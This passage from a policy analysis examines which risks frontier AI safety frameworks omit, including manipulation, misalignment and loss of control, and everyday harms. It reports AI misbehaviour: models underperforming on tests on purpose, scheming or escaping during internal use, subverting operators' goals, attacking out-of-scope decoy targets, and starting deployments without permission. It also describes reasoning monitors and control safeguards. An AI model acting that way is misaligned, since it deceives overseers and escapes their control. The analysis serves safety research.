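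Other developers' practice suggests that a risk can go on the list before good tests exist. The Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, names advanced autonomous behaviour as one of three domains on which its members are reaching consensus, even though it says that established methods for assessing it are lacking. The Forum's four features of a suitable risk do not include measurability either. SaferAI is not entirely consistent on this point, since G42 said it had used ease of measurement to set priorities when it refined its list with SaferAI and METR. SaferAI seems to object to treating measurability as a strict requirement.

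The "net new" condition sensibly excludes harm that people could cause just as easily with a search engine, since a developer can do little about it. But it is difficult to decide what counts as an existing tool. OpenAI leaves frontier AI out of the comparison. Meta's 2025 wording did not, so a competitor's release could have removed a risk from Meta's list.

Meta's thresholds raised the same problem. They depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a rule METR quotes. Meta reasoned that each scenario was an essential step toward a catastrophe, so if its model did not uniquely enable that step, the step would remain a barrier and the model could not be used to cause the catastrophe.

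This reasoning fails when two models have the same ability. Suppose Meta's model and a competitor's can both guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. Neither model uniquely enables the procedure, but its difficulty no longer stops novices. If both companies used Meta's rule, each could cite the other's model and neither would have to act.

Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk relative to their competitors could weaken standards together. They include OpenAI, because a clause in its framework makes release decisions depend partly on how much risk other companies accept. OpenAI does not make this comparison when it chooses which risks to track.

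Meta has since fixed much of its part of the problem. It now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and models from two companies can both meet that test. Meta also asks whether an outcome is currently impossible without general-purpose AI, according to the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. That wording appears to keep Meta from counting a competitor's model as an existing tool.

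The condition about speed excludes harms that develop gradually, unless they also cannot be remedied. The Frontier Model Forum defends this by arguing that sudden harms may come without warning and leave no time to react, so developers have to prepare for them in advance. This argument depends on somebody noticing slower harms and responding to them, but a framework that leaves those harms out makes nobody responsible for doing so.

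### Harmful manipulation against each condition

Neither company has shown which of its conditions harmful manipulation meets. Applying the conditions to an example helps show how much room for judgement they leave. METR gives malicious election interference as an example of the risk. A hostile group could, for instance, use a model to hold persuasive, personalised conversations with millions of voters.

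The pathway is plausible enough. For its other risks, Meta wanted tests to cover only an essential part of the pathway, so testers would not have to simulate a whole election, which nobody can do. They can measure whether talking to a model changes somebody's mind, and Google DeepMind has run such tests. Manipulation should therefore meet the standard Meta used for cyberattacks.

OpenAI could more easily object that manipulation isn't measurable. It wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a change of opinion in a study is only a rough guide to how people will vote. But OpenAI has set a risk tier for manipulation in its other framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, and the EU code it signed requires such tiers to be measurable. OpenAI also tracks the risk of automated AI research, even though tests for it are imprecise too. Anthropic's assessment of that risk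 relied partly on the impressions of one of its own officers. Whether the objection holds for manipulation depends on how closely a test must track severe harm.

OpenAI's best reason for leaving manipulation out is probably that the harm may not be severe enough. An election can be rigged without killing anybody or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. For the scenario to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a critic has to add further steps, such as a deceived leader starting a war, and each step makes it more speculative. Meta's definition of a catastrophe set no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so a rigged election that did lasting damage to a democracy might have qualified.

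OpenAI's definition also sets a high threshold by the industry's own standards. The Frontier Model Forum describes catastrophic economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, and cites a British government register that classes more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. A manipulation campaign that set off a financial panic costing $50 billion would fit the Forum's description of catastrophic damage but fall short of OpenAI's definition.

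Whether manipulation is net new depends largely on how it is described. Governments have long been able to spread propaganda and interfere in elections, so "a state influences an election" is not new, but "a few people with little money hold a tailored conversation with every undecided voter" might be. OpenAI and Meta both consider the scale and cost of an outcome and who could bring it about. A developer can make almost any harm look new or old by including or omitting these details.

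Whether a risk meets the last condition also depends on how it is described. An election result takes effect on a known date and is very hard to reverse, so a single decisive campaign could meet it. A slow loss of trust in elections probably couldn't, unless Meta or OpenAI accepted that the loss could not be remedied.

Meta's own list makes its omission harder to defend. One of the six catastrophic outcomes it listed in 2025 was widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". Scammers were manipulating people long before chatbots, and their victims' losses add up gradually. If Meta thought large-scale fraud met all four conditions, it needed to explain why a political campaign using much the same techniques did not. Meta may have considered financial losses easier to establish than political harm, but it didn't say so.

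Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether manipulation meets most of the conditions, so SaferAI's request for a specific reason is worth taking seriously. Critics have little to respond to when the only reason given is that manipulation "does not fit the criteria". If OpenAI said that manipulation fails the severity condition, they could argue about wars and financial crises, or about whether the definition is too narrow. If it said that manipulation isn't measurable, they could point to Google DeepMind's tests.

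### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons for leaving some harms out of a safety framework. A framework is mostly a set of promises to add protections or stop if a model can do something dangerous. If the company can't tell when a model has reached that point, it may never act on the promise, or may act only when it wants to, and the public may feel safer than it should. Google DeepMind dealt with this problem by including manipulation and calling the threshold exploratory. That gives outsiders something to examine, but it is a weaker promise than a threshold with a settled test.

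Frameworks also require drastic responses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these can include limiting a model's release or halting its development, and argues that only a few risks justify them. It compares frameworks with nuclear energy, finance and national security, where organisations separate ordinary risks from those that need exceptional precautions. A company that had to consider halting development over every harm a chatbot might cause would soon stop taking the requirement seriously.

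Limited resources strengthen the case for leaving some risks out. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, unlike a nuclear power station, which has one main purpose, so a developer has to choose among a vast number of possible harms. Meta said its approach would let it concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes. Its reasoning has some merit, since the shortage of human uplift trials shows that companies haven't finished testing even the risks already on their lists.

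The Forum also argues that countries generally agree about the risks that frameworks cover, while cultural differences may affect how people see other AI risks. Manipulation is an obvious example, though the Forum doesn't mention it here. Even governments that agree about nerve gas disagree strongly about where political persuasion becomes manipulation, and an American company might reasonably hesitate to draw that line for everyone. But the EU has drawn one in its code, and Google DeepMind and NVIDIA both name manipulation as a risk.

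Finally, developers say they manage other harms elsewhere. OpenAI describes its framework as one part of a "wider safety stack", and Meta says its broader governance covers more risks than its framework does. This may well be true, and SaferAI's scores can't rule it out because SaferAI scored only frameworks. But outsiders can't easily check a general reference to other policies. They would need to know which policy deals with manipulation, what would trigger a response and what the company would then do.

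These are good arguments for a short list, but they don't justify leaving the omissions unexplained. A developer can explain why a risk is missing without setting a test or a threshold, or promising to halt development. OpenAI explained its decision about nuclear weapons in one paragraph.

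## The criticism that early frameworks omitted misalignment and loss of control

When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the AI Lab Watch website, complained in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that its safeguards for deploying models were "kinda vague and only about misuse". He gave more detailed objections in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024). In the comments under that post, a Google DeepMind employee conceded the point about misuse and explained that the company had started with deliberate misuse because those risks "seemed more likely to us to appear first".

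Critics have similarly argued that other developers prepared for people misusing a model but planned very little for a model acting against its developer's wishes.

### Why tests for misuse can miss misalignment

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines misuse as threat actors using the dangerous abilities of a released or stolen model to cause harm. A developer can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting who may use it, watching for abuse, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

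Most of these safeguards do little against a misaligned model. A filter on customers' requests, for example, has no effect on a model that damages the company's own research while employees are using it. Security helps more, because it can prevent a model from escaping as well as prevent theft.

Tests for misuse measure what a model can do on request, but misalignment also depends on what it does without being asked. OpenAI's tests of Astra covered both. A hacking benchmark measured the model's skill, and decoy targets showed whether it would attack systems outside its task, which a high benchmark score would not have revealed.

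Testers also usually assume that the model is trying its best. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that highly capable models will probably be able to do badly on purpose. If so, the tests are least reliable just after a large jump in ability, when a developer most needs them.

A test before a model's public release may come too late, because staff may already be using the model inside the company. Stein-Perlman told Google DeepMind that he worried more about a model "scheming and escaping" during internal use than about staff misusing it.

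### What developers had written by March 2025

The table groups the twelve frameworks in METR's March 2025 survey by how they dealt with misalignment or loss of control, and adds the first version of Google DeepMind's framework for comparison.

| Treatment of the risk | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Named, with capability thresholds | Google DeepMind (version 2.0) |
| Named, without a capability threshold | Naver, xAI (draft) |
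| Covered only through autonomy or automated AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (version 1.0), Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Left out | Cohere, G42, Meta, NVIDIA |

The three oldest frameworks covered the risk indirectly. In 2024, METR listed autonomous replication and automated AI research among the threats they covered. Both are relevant because a model that couldn't keep itself running or do useful research would have far more trouble escaping human control.

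Under 2023 rules that METR quotes, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards in the "model autonomy" category was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

Anthropic mentioned misalignment more directly but set no threshold for it. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's March 2025 policy gave an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a "future" risk, and that Anthropic expected to adapt the policy to such risks later.

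Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had seven capability levels in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The single autonomy level covered a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind defined the whole domain as "the potential misuse" of such models and explained the danger mainly in terms of bad actors, though readers could easily take this capability for a loss-of-control risk. It also defined the risk from automated AI research as misuse. "Misaligned AI" appeared only in a list of future work, where the company wrote that the risk of systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require new tests and safeguards.

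A test for that autonomy level could still have given a useful warning, because a model needs much the same abilities to copy itself whether or not a criminal has told it to. The weakness was in Google DeepMind's planned responses, which were to protect the weights and manage people's access to the dangerous ability. The closest the company came to watching the model itself was automated monitoring of large internal deployments, which it presented as protection against "inappropriate internal access".

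Google DeepMind largely accepted this criticism in version 2.0 of its framework. It removed the autonomy domain, explaining that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. It added that autonomy, considered only as a misuse risk, did not require heightened safeguards on deployed models.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* omitted more, and came near the subject only twice. Meta promised to consider automated AI research in its evaluations, and it acknowledged, as Stelling and colleagues note, that deception could undermine the reliability of test results. Meta therefore treated a deceptive model as an obstacle to measuring other dangers rather than as a danger in itself.

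"Omitted" is accurate for Meta, G42 and NVIDIA, and for Cohere, which openly rejected autonomy risks. It is less fair to the other early frameworks, whose developers tested for some of the abilities a misaligned model would need but had hardly planned for the possibility that the model was misaligned.

### What the critics objected to

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about Google DeepMind was that it had described plans but committed to almost nothing. He gave it some credit for a "brief mention of alignment and control" and thought its four domains were good.

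He was harsher about OpenAI. He considered its thresholds far too high and found almost no protections for models the company used internally. He called Anthropic's policy "promising", even though it lacked tests and safety practices for ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic planned for more dangerous models.

A commenter thought this was unfair to OpenAI. The commenter argued that OpenAI had at least written down how it would handle risks beyond misuse, while Anthropic had avoided the hardest part of the problem by not yet making any commitments about ASL-4. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic "knows and says there's a big hole", and that Anthropic applied the same rules to internal use as to public release.

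The reviewers were partly judging different things. OpenAI's thresholds gave outsiders something specific to criticise, which helps in reviewing coverage. But a threshold that is much too high offers no more protection than having none, and it can look more reassuring. Anthropic's rule for internal use also mattered more for misalignment than for most other risks.

Collman and colleagues criticized Anthropic more sharply, pointing out that the company demonstrated a model subverting its operators' goals only a couple of months after classing this as a future risk. They asked how much further capabilities had to progress before the risk became a present one. They also noted that Anthropic had standards for deploying and securing models but none for training them, although the company knew that training could be dangerous.

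The three reviewers published their review in a series run by MIRI, a research institute, and they believe that building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. Few frameworks could satisfy reviewers who believe this. However, their point about Anthropic doesn't depend on that belief, because its evidence came from Anthropic's own research.

### How well the developers' replies hold up

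Google DeepMind reasonably addressed misuse first in 2024, and it added misalignment to its framework within nine months. It had also described the framework as complementing its alignment research, although a research programme does not commit a company to any particular safeguard. When version 2.0 of the framework appeared, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) still called deceptive models a theoretical problem. A year later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust.

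Meta's omission is harder to excuse because other developers had been covering at least autonomy for more than a year when it published its framework. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its own framework the next day.

Developers can also argue that nobody knows how a loss of control would unfold, so there is no agreed threat model for it. The argument has some merit, since Meta wrote as recently as April 2026 that threat modelling for loss of control "remains nascent".

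But Meta's 2026 framework also shows how a developer can work around the problem. Meta's researchers found that many paths to losing control involve failures of the same few control mechanisms, so the framework lists those failures instead of every catastrophe that might follow. The two it currently lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation. People who disagree about how an AI disaster would happen can still agree that a company should keep both abilities.

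The drawback of this approach is that Meta has to assume that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once a system stopped performing as intended, and it doesn't say how likely or how large that harm would be. A sceptic could reject the assumption, but the approach is still a much better response to uncertainty than saying nothing, because it gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

The lack of a valid test is a stronger excuse for omitting misalignment than for omitting most other risks. A model's honesty, unlike its skill at chemistry, might change if it detects that it is being tested. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cautions that many of the most worrying examples of misaligned behaviour come from controlled experiments in which researchers deliberately create the conflict they want to study. Such experiments show that a model can behave badly, but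 are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Reassuring results are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low) that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of their own. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* and raised new concerns that materially affected its scope. They also warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes itself.

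When tests are poor, developers can word a threshold to reflect how little the results prove, as Google DeepMind did in version 2.0 of its framework. A model reaches the lower of its two misalignment levels when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. An inconclusive test therefore counts against the model, whereas leaving the risk out until a good test exists lets the uncertainty count in the model's favor. Meta adopted similar wording in 2026 for some of its tests.

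OpenAI's 2023 framework, as Collman and colleagues quote it, described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe that the company could reasonably envision. On this view, capability thresholds can stand in for a separate misalignment category, because a model that can't hack, replicate or do research can't cause a disaster by those means, even if it is misaligned.

The argument works while models remain well below the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments that a developer can use in a safety case:

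- **Inability:** the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- **Control:** the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Capability thresholds support only the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. Once a model crosses a threshold, as Astra did for cyberattacks, the developer has to show either that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not try to cause harm. A framework that covers only misuse gives the developer no way to show either.

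Crossing the threshold also has to trigger the right safeguards. Of OpenAI's current High thresholds, only the one for cyberattacks calls for protections against a misaligned model, so crossing the one for AI research might not trigger those protections.

### How developers came to cover the risk

Google DeepMind was the first leading company to address this omission. Version 2.0 of its framework introduced two levels for instrumental reasoning, based on how well a model understands its own situation and how covertly it could act. For the lower level, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. For the higher level, which covers models that such monitoring can no longer keep in check, it listed only "future work". The company declined to say how likely deceptive models were.

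With version 3.0 in September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* began to name misalignment as a type of risk, alongside misuse and machine learning research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that models able to speed up AI research bring a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, partly because developers will probably build them into their own work. The company therefore extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research. This largely met Stein-Perlman's objection about internal use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that version 3.1, in April 2026, merged the two domains.

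Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable misalignment risk in version 3.0 of its safety framework because the misalignment levels were still tentative.

In April 2025, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into more precise risks, but weakened its commitments by moving all of those risks except automated AI research to its Research Categories, which have no thresholds. A year later, OpenAI's second framework added tiers for loss of control.

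xAI approached the risk from the other side. Most developers that covered loss of control through autonomy tested what a model could do, whereas xAI tested whether it would lie under pressure. That is closer to the heart of misalignment, but a score for honesty gives no idea of how much damage a dishonest model could do. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had put numbers on the harm it would not accept from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and had set no equivalent for loss of control.

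Under its 2026 framework, Meta tests both a model's capabilities and its tendencies. It first runs fairly simple "checkpoint" tests, such as whether the model can consistently finish programming tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If the model passes any checkpoint, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer. These also examine the model's tendencies, including its tendency to deceive.

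Meta's numbers for those tendencies are quite permissive. For example, it would accept a score of at least 40% on MASK, the benchmark xAI uses for lying under pressure, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the MASK figure measures honesty, a model could lie more often than xAI's limit allows and still be acceptable to Meta. Meta weighs these scores with other evidence and does not treat them as decisive.

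Besides the two failures it lists, Meta acknowledges two more that it can't yet measure well enough to include: people becoming unable to review or override AI decisions, and an AI system getting outside the company's control boundaries. The first could happen gradually, even without a deceptive model, as an organisation comes to depend on AI and its staff lose the skills to check it.

Anthropic's current policy also has a threshold for misaligned AI systems, so by the summer of 2026 all five leading developers with published frameworks named the risk somewhere in them.

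### Missing safeguards for loss of control

A framework can name the risk without having measures to address it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks of 2025 on what they call assurance processes, which are meant to keep a model safe if it might act against its developer. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Scores for safeguards against misuse were also low, but the best frameworks reached 40%, and the best score for security was 74%.

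SaferAI's criteria for the 6% covered a plan to develop safeguards, evidence that the safeguards would be good enough, and a statement of the assumptions they depend on. A company without finished safeguards could have earned a fair amount of credit for a credible research plan, so the low scores mean that even the plans were weak.

Stelling and colleagues criticize developers for offering research directions instead of concrete measures. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its models were safe but did not explain how it would do so. OpenAI listed conditions that its safeguards should ensure, including that the model could not carry out tasks autonomously, but it can hardly rely on that condition for models it sells as agents. The criticism applies only partly to Google DeepMind, which wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for its higher misalignment level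 but had already proposed the automated monitor for the lower one.

These scores are for the 2025 frameworks, but much of the criticism also applies to Meta's new one. For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of a safeguard standard in which the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to bypass its restrictions. For loss of control, Meta plans to expand its detection systems, prepare safety cases, research ways to keep models open to monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are sensible, but an outsider could not check whether any of them was good enough.

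Stelling and colleagues accept that developers may be vague because the science is unsettled. Researchers disagree about how much existing methods can do. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's 2024 post, who had worked on methods for controlling untrusted models, estimated that careful, practical countermeasures could keep the risk from deploying ASL-4 models below 5% without new theory, but that getting it below 1% would probably take something stronger. Another commenter doubted that a company would invest enough in such countermeasures if it thought a less careful competitor was one to three months behind.

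If the optimist is right, developers already have measures they could write into their frameworks. The worry about competition is a reason to add them early, because when a competitor is catching up, a company will find it harder to quietly drop a specific safeguard it has already published.

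## The criticism that frameworks ignore everyday and societal harms

While some critics wanted developers to consider more distant risks by including misalignment in their frameworks, others complain that developers prepare for one sudden disaster and overlook harms that are already happening or building up slowly.

A panellist for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index called the usual focus of companies' risk assessments "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Elsewhere, the index describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. In one, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. The panel also criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had mass-produced child sexual abuse material and "nudified" pictures of people, including minors.

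None of this would cross a threshold in either company's main framework. OpenAI's covers harm to thousands of people, and xAI's concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Deaths linked to separate conversations could add up to a large number, but OpenAI also requires a tracked harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", and it could argue that a company can fix a faulty chatbot after the first cases.

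Better coverage of misalignment might not address these harms either, because a model that flatters a distressed user or obeys a hacker is not pursuing hidden aims of its own. One panellist argued that the largest risks to have materialised so far, "psychosis/suicide and cybersecurity", arise partly because alignment is working "too well".

The institute admits that its grades for current harms leave out much of the damage, including AI-associated psychosis, self-harm, wrongful deaths, the erosion of users' cognitive independence, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental harm. Many of these are hard to measure or to attribute to one company.

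Even so, having a framework for catastrophes is evidently a poor guide to how a company handles ordinary harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no safety framework, each got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI, which have one, got a D- and an F.

### Catastrophes without a single cause

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the different argument that small harms can add up to a catastrophe. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined how the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy measured catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so Anthropic inferred it from test results, and Kasirzadeh asked whether the inference was sound.

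Anthropic had defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened otherwise. Kasirzadeh objected that this definition covers only one model at a time. An attacker might combine several models that had each passed their safety tests, or automation across many industries might do cumulative damage that no single system would do.

She also objected to the word "directly". AI could contribute to a disaster through a long chain of causes, for example by setting off an arms race, worsening climate change through its energy use, or spreading misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions.

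Kasirzadeh's third objection was that Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe without rigorously justifying those figures. She warned that a company could argue that a catastrophe requires a higher death toll to put its model in a lower risk class.

Kasirzadeh sets out the underlying theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the conventional view, which she illustrates with the philosopher Toby Ord, an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event. She adds an "accumulative" kind, in which ethical and social risks that each seem survivable build up until they pass critical thresholds. If she is right, even people who care only about catastrophes should want a policy about catastrophes to cover some everyday harms.

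Her evidence consists of scenarios and conceptual analysis, which show that such a path is possible but not how likely it is. Anthropic has also replaced the 2023 policy several times. But OpenAI and Meta still require a causal pathway from a model to the harm, which is much easier for a developer to trace for a nerve agent than for a loss of public trust.

It is harder to decide what a developer should do about a harm to which it contributes only a little. A company can withhold a model if tests show that it can help build a weapon, but withholding a model that is one of many things weakening trust in elections might change almost nothing. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and tracing complex causal chains, but concedes that predicting indirect effects over the long term is enormously complex. One of her proposals is to complement the existing frameworks with others, so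 companies wouldn't have to put everything in one document.

### Discrimination, fundamental rights and concentration of power

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's framework with a later version of the AI Risk Repository, which has 24 subdomains. They concluded that OpenAI gives no priority to evaluating 21 of them, including unfair discrimination, overreliance on AI and the centralisation of power. According to their table, though, OpenAI promises some research on three of the 21.

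Coggins and colleagues also found gaps within the subdomains that OpenAI's framework does cover. The weapons subdomain includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, but the framework does not call for tests of either. This gap has become more important because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

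Coggins and colleagues borrow a method from the study of how people use objects, sorting each provision by how strongly it pushes someone to act. On this scale, OpenAI's framework "requests" tests for cyberattacks but only "allows" tests for discrimination, which is a fair description of what excluding a risk means in practice. They also say the framework "demands" nothing, since it is only a PDF and the chief executive can bypass it. The point about the chief executive is serious, but the one about the PDF would apply to any company policy, however many risks it listed.

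Capability thresholds suit some of these harms badly, so adding more risks to the frameworks would not necessarily solve the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites risks to fundamental rights as an example of those that a model's performance alone does not reveal. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on who applies, what the employer does with the results and whether a rejected candidate can appeal. The paper notes that many harms emerge only after other companies have built a model into their products, whereas developers often assess models early.

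Researchers disagree about how much improving the thresholds could help. According to the same paper, Raman and colleagues (2025) propose thresholds for toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, while Yeung (2025) sees serious difficulties in describing such harms in the terms of risk management.

Concentration of power fits safety frameworks even less well. It depends on who controls the most capable models and how far behind everyone else is, which tests of a single model can't measure. A developer that set a threshold for it would also have to decide when its own success had become dangerous. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk unassessed.

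### Broader lists at NVIDIA and Cohere

The NVIDIA and Cohere frameworks cover a broader list of risks. NVIDIA's includes discrimination at scale, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outputs and child sexual exploitation. But neither has capability thresholds, and METR does not list either among the frameworks with conditions for halting a release.

NVIDIA's framework, by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

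Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4 points, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2. A harm that happens instantly gets 2 for speed, and a gradual or cumulative one gets 0.5.

Suppose that a model discriminates very often (4), with permanent effects (2), through a hidden fault (2) that occurs uniformly (1). If the harm builds up gradually, the score is 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30. If it is instantaneous, the score is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. The gradual harm scores more than a third lower, though its victims may be no better off. The formula also measures severity only by duration and speed, which leaves out how many people a hazard affects and how badly it hurts them.

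NVIDIA mentions two benchmarks for biased language, BBQ and BOLD, but sets no passing score. It says that mapping specific controls to risks across all its models is "infeasible", and lets engineering teams choose controls for their own products. In its worked example, which is about disinformation, three safeguards cut a model's score from 49 to 5. No combination of the points in NVIDIA's table produces 49, so the example can't be a real calculation.

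NVIDIA's one firm safeguard is that any frontier model falls into its highest risk category and needs approval from a body such as the company's AI ethics committee. But a model is put in that category because of its broad abilities or autonomy, regardless of how biased it is. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, so this safeguard was largely hypothetical.

Cohere (2025) was more specific, because it tied each harm to a way businesses use its models. It rated discrimination as highly likely and highly severe when a model summarises CVs for hiring managers. It rated child sexual exploitation as very high in severity but unlikely, because employers usually restrict what staff can do with company software.

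Cohere's safeguards are also fairly concrete. The company rebalances unrepresentative training data, tests models in the languages its customers use, and publishes results on the BOLD bias benchmark. It recognises that a model could do harm by refusing more often to summarise non-English CVs than English ones.

The standard for release is weaker. Cohere's rule that a new model must not be significantly worse than the last works better for bias than for biological weapons, because Cohere describes tests for bias and a bad result could delay a release. But meeting the rule doesn't show that the previous model was fair enough, so a tool that disadvantages one group of applicants could pass year after year. Cohere also leaves monitoring to customers who run its models privately, and notes in a footnote that they may have their own legal duties not to discriminate.

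### Whether other policies cover these harms

Developers say they handle such harms through usage policies and product safety work, and that the law already applies to many of these harms. They can also argue that bias is a poor trigger for holding back a release, since every model is biased to some degree.

Usage policies cover some of the harms that safety frameworks omit. Cohere's *Usage Policy*, for instance, bans using its services for child sexual exploitation. Such rules help when a user sets out to do something wrong, but they offer little protection when a manager uses a biased CV summary as intended or when somebody comes to depend on a chatbot.

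Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, fairness, hallucinations and disallowed content, even though its framework didn't require these tests. But they object that the framework gives no guidance on safeguards for these risks.

In a much wider study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored how fully each report covered seven subjects, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). The table shows average scores for five companies with safety frameworks. It omits two of the subjects, the financial cost of models and the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

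| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance across groups | Environment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Cohere, whose framework lists discrimination as a risk, reports on bias and unequal performance more fully than most other developers. Listing a risk may encourage a company to report on it, but one company is weak evidence, and Google scored higher for its reporting on bias without listing that risk.

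Across the whole study, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The difference in effort is smaller than this gap implies, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects. They also scored what developers disclosed, and developers may have tested more than they disclosed. Anthropic has the lowest scores in the table for bias, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the highest grade for current harms.

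Reuel and colleagues report that disclosure about bias and the environment has declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for early models but only vaguely for its latest. Average scores for environmental disclosure fell from about 2 in mid-2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The decline in bias disclosure is less certain, since the average that quarter, 1.09, was the highest since early 2023.

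The study's ten interviews help explain the pattern. One employee of a commercial developer said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation", which supports the companies' defence. But the same person said that bias is "not a priority right now", citing the political climate. The employee added that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

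That last remark suggests that the law can make companies test for these harms, but the law covers some of them better than others. Someone who loses a job because of a biased tool, or whose relative dies by suicide, can try to sue, but only after the harm has happened. Nobody has an obvious legal claim for a gradual loss of public trust or for a company's growing power.

Developers could keep their frameworks short and still answer much of the criticism by publishing a companion policy for everyday harms. In a section on dependence on chatbots, for example, a developer could state which signs of harm it monitors after release, how many cases would lead it to change the product, and who outside the company can check the figures.

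## The demand to search for risks not yet on the list

The omissions discussed so far all involve risks that somebody had already named. Stelling and colleagues also wanted developers to have open-ended risk identification, a standing process for finding dangers outside the categories they already test, but found almost nothing of this kind in the twelve frameworks.

### Why a fixed list is not enough

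A list of risks reflects what its writers were worried about at the time. AI developers are trying to build models with abilities no earlier model had, and Stelling and colleagues argue that the resulting harms may differ from those anyone expected. Older high-risk industries became safer gradually by learning from accidents, but that is a poor plan if the first accident could be irreversible or affect the whole world.

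A new ability can also change a risk that is already on the list. SaferAI's example is a longer context window, which lets a model take in more text at once. A model that can't plan a virology experiment from memory might manage it when given many manuals to read, and a test that doesn't supply the manuals would miss the change. SaferAI therefore gives credit for finding new ways a known harm could happen, as well as new harms.

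Unexpected risks can also come from what a developer connects a model to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many frameworks focus on what models can do or tend to do, and cover "affordances", such as the tools and access a model has, less systematically. A model that answers questions in a chat window might score the same on a capability test as a copy with access to a company's payment system, but the second copy could do much more damage.

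### What SaferAI asks developers to do

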